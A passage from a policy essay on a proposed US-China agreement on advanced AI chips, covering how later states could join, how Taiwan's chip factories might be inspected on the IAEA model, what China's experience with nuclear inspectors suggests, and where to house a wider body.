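One remedy is to apply the same threshold to everyone and offer later members something in return, such as access to chips or approved models. The United States and China could also agree that chips made with their equipment may go only to states that have joined. The United States already tries to control who rents advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A new member would have to declare its large sites, pass laws that bind its companies, and admit inspectors. If the two founders let others join on published terms, neither could keep out the other's allies by refusing consent.

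Taiwan is the hardest case, because a company there makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing would not accept Taiwan's government as a party to an agreement. However, the IAEA has inspected nuclear material in Taiwan for decades under a special arrangement, although Taiwan is not a member. An AI inspectorate might inspect chip factories there in the same way, without settling Taiwan's status.

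China has experience with international inspectors too. The forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that Chinese regulators may lack the independence to enforce a treaty, but that the IAEA inspects facilities in China alongside two Chinese nuclear authorities. This is a useful precedent for working with regulators whom other governments would not trust alone, though less so for detecting cheating, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection.

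The two governments would also have to agree on where to house the wider system. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives, while Trump rejects global regulation. They could postpone that argument by signing a short bilateral agreement with an accession clause and creating a larger body once enough other states had joined. States asked to join later could fairly object if the founders had already fixed every threshold, so the clause should also set a date for all members to review the limits.
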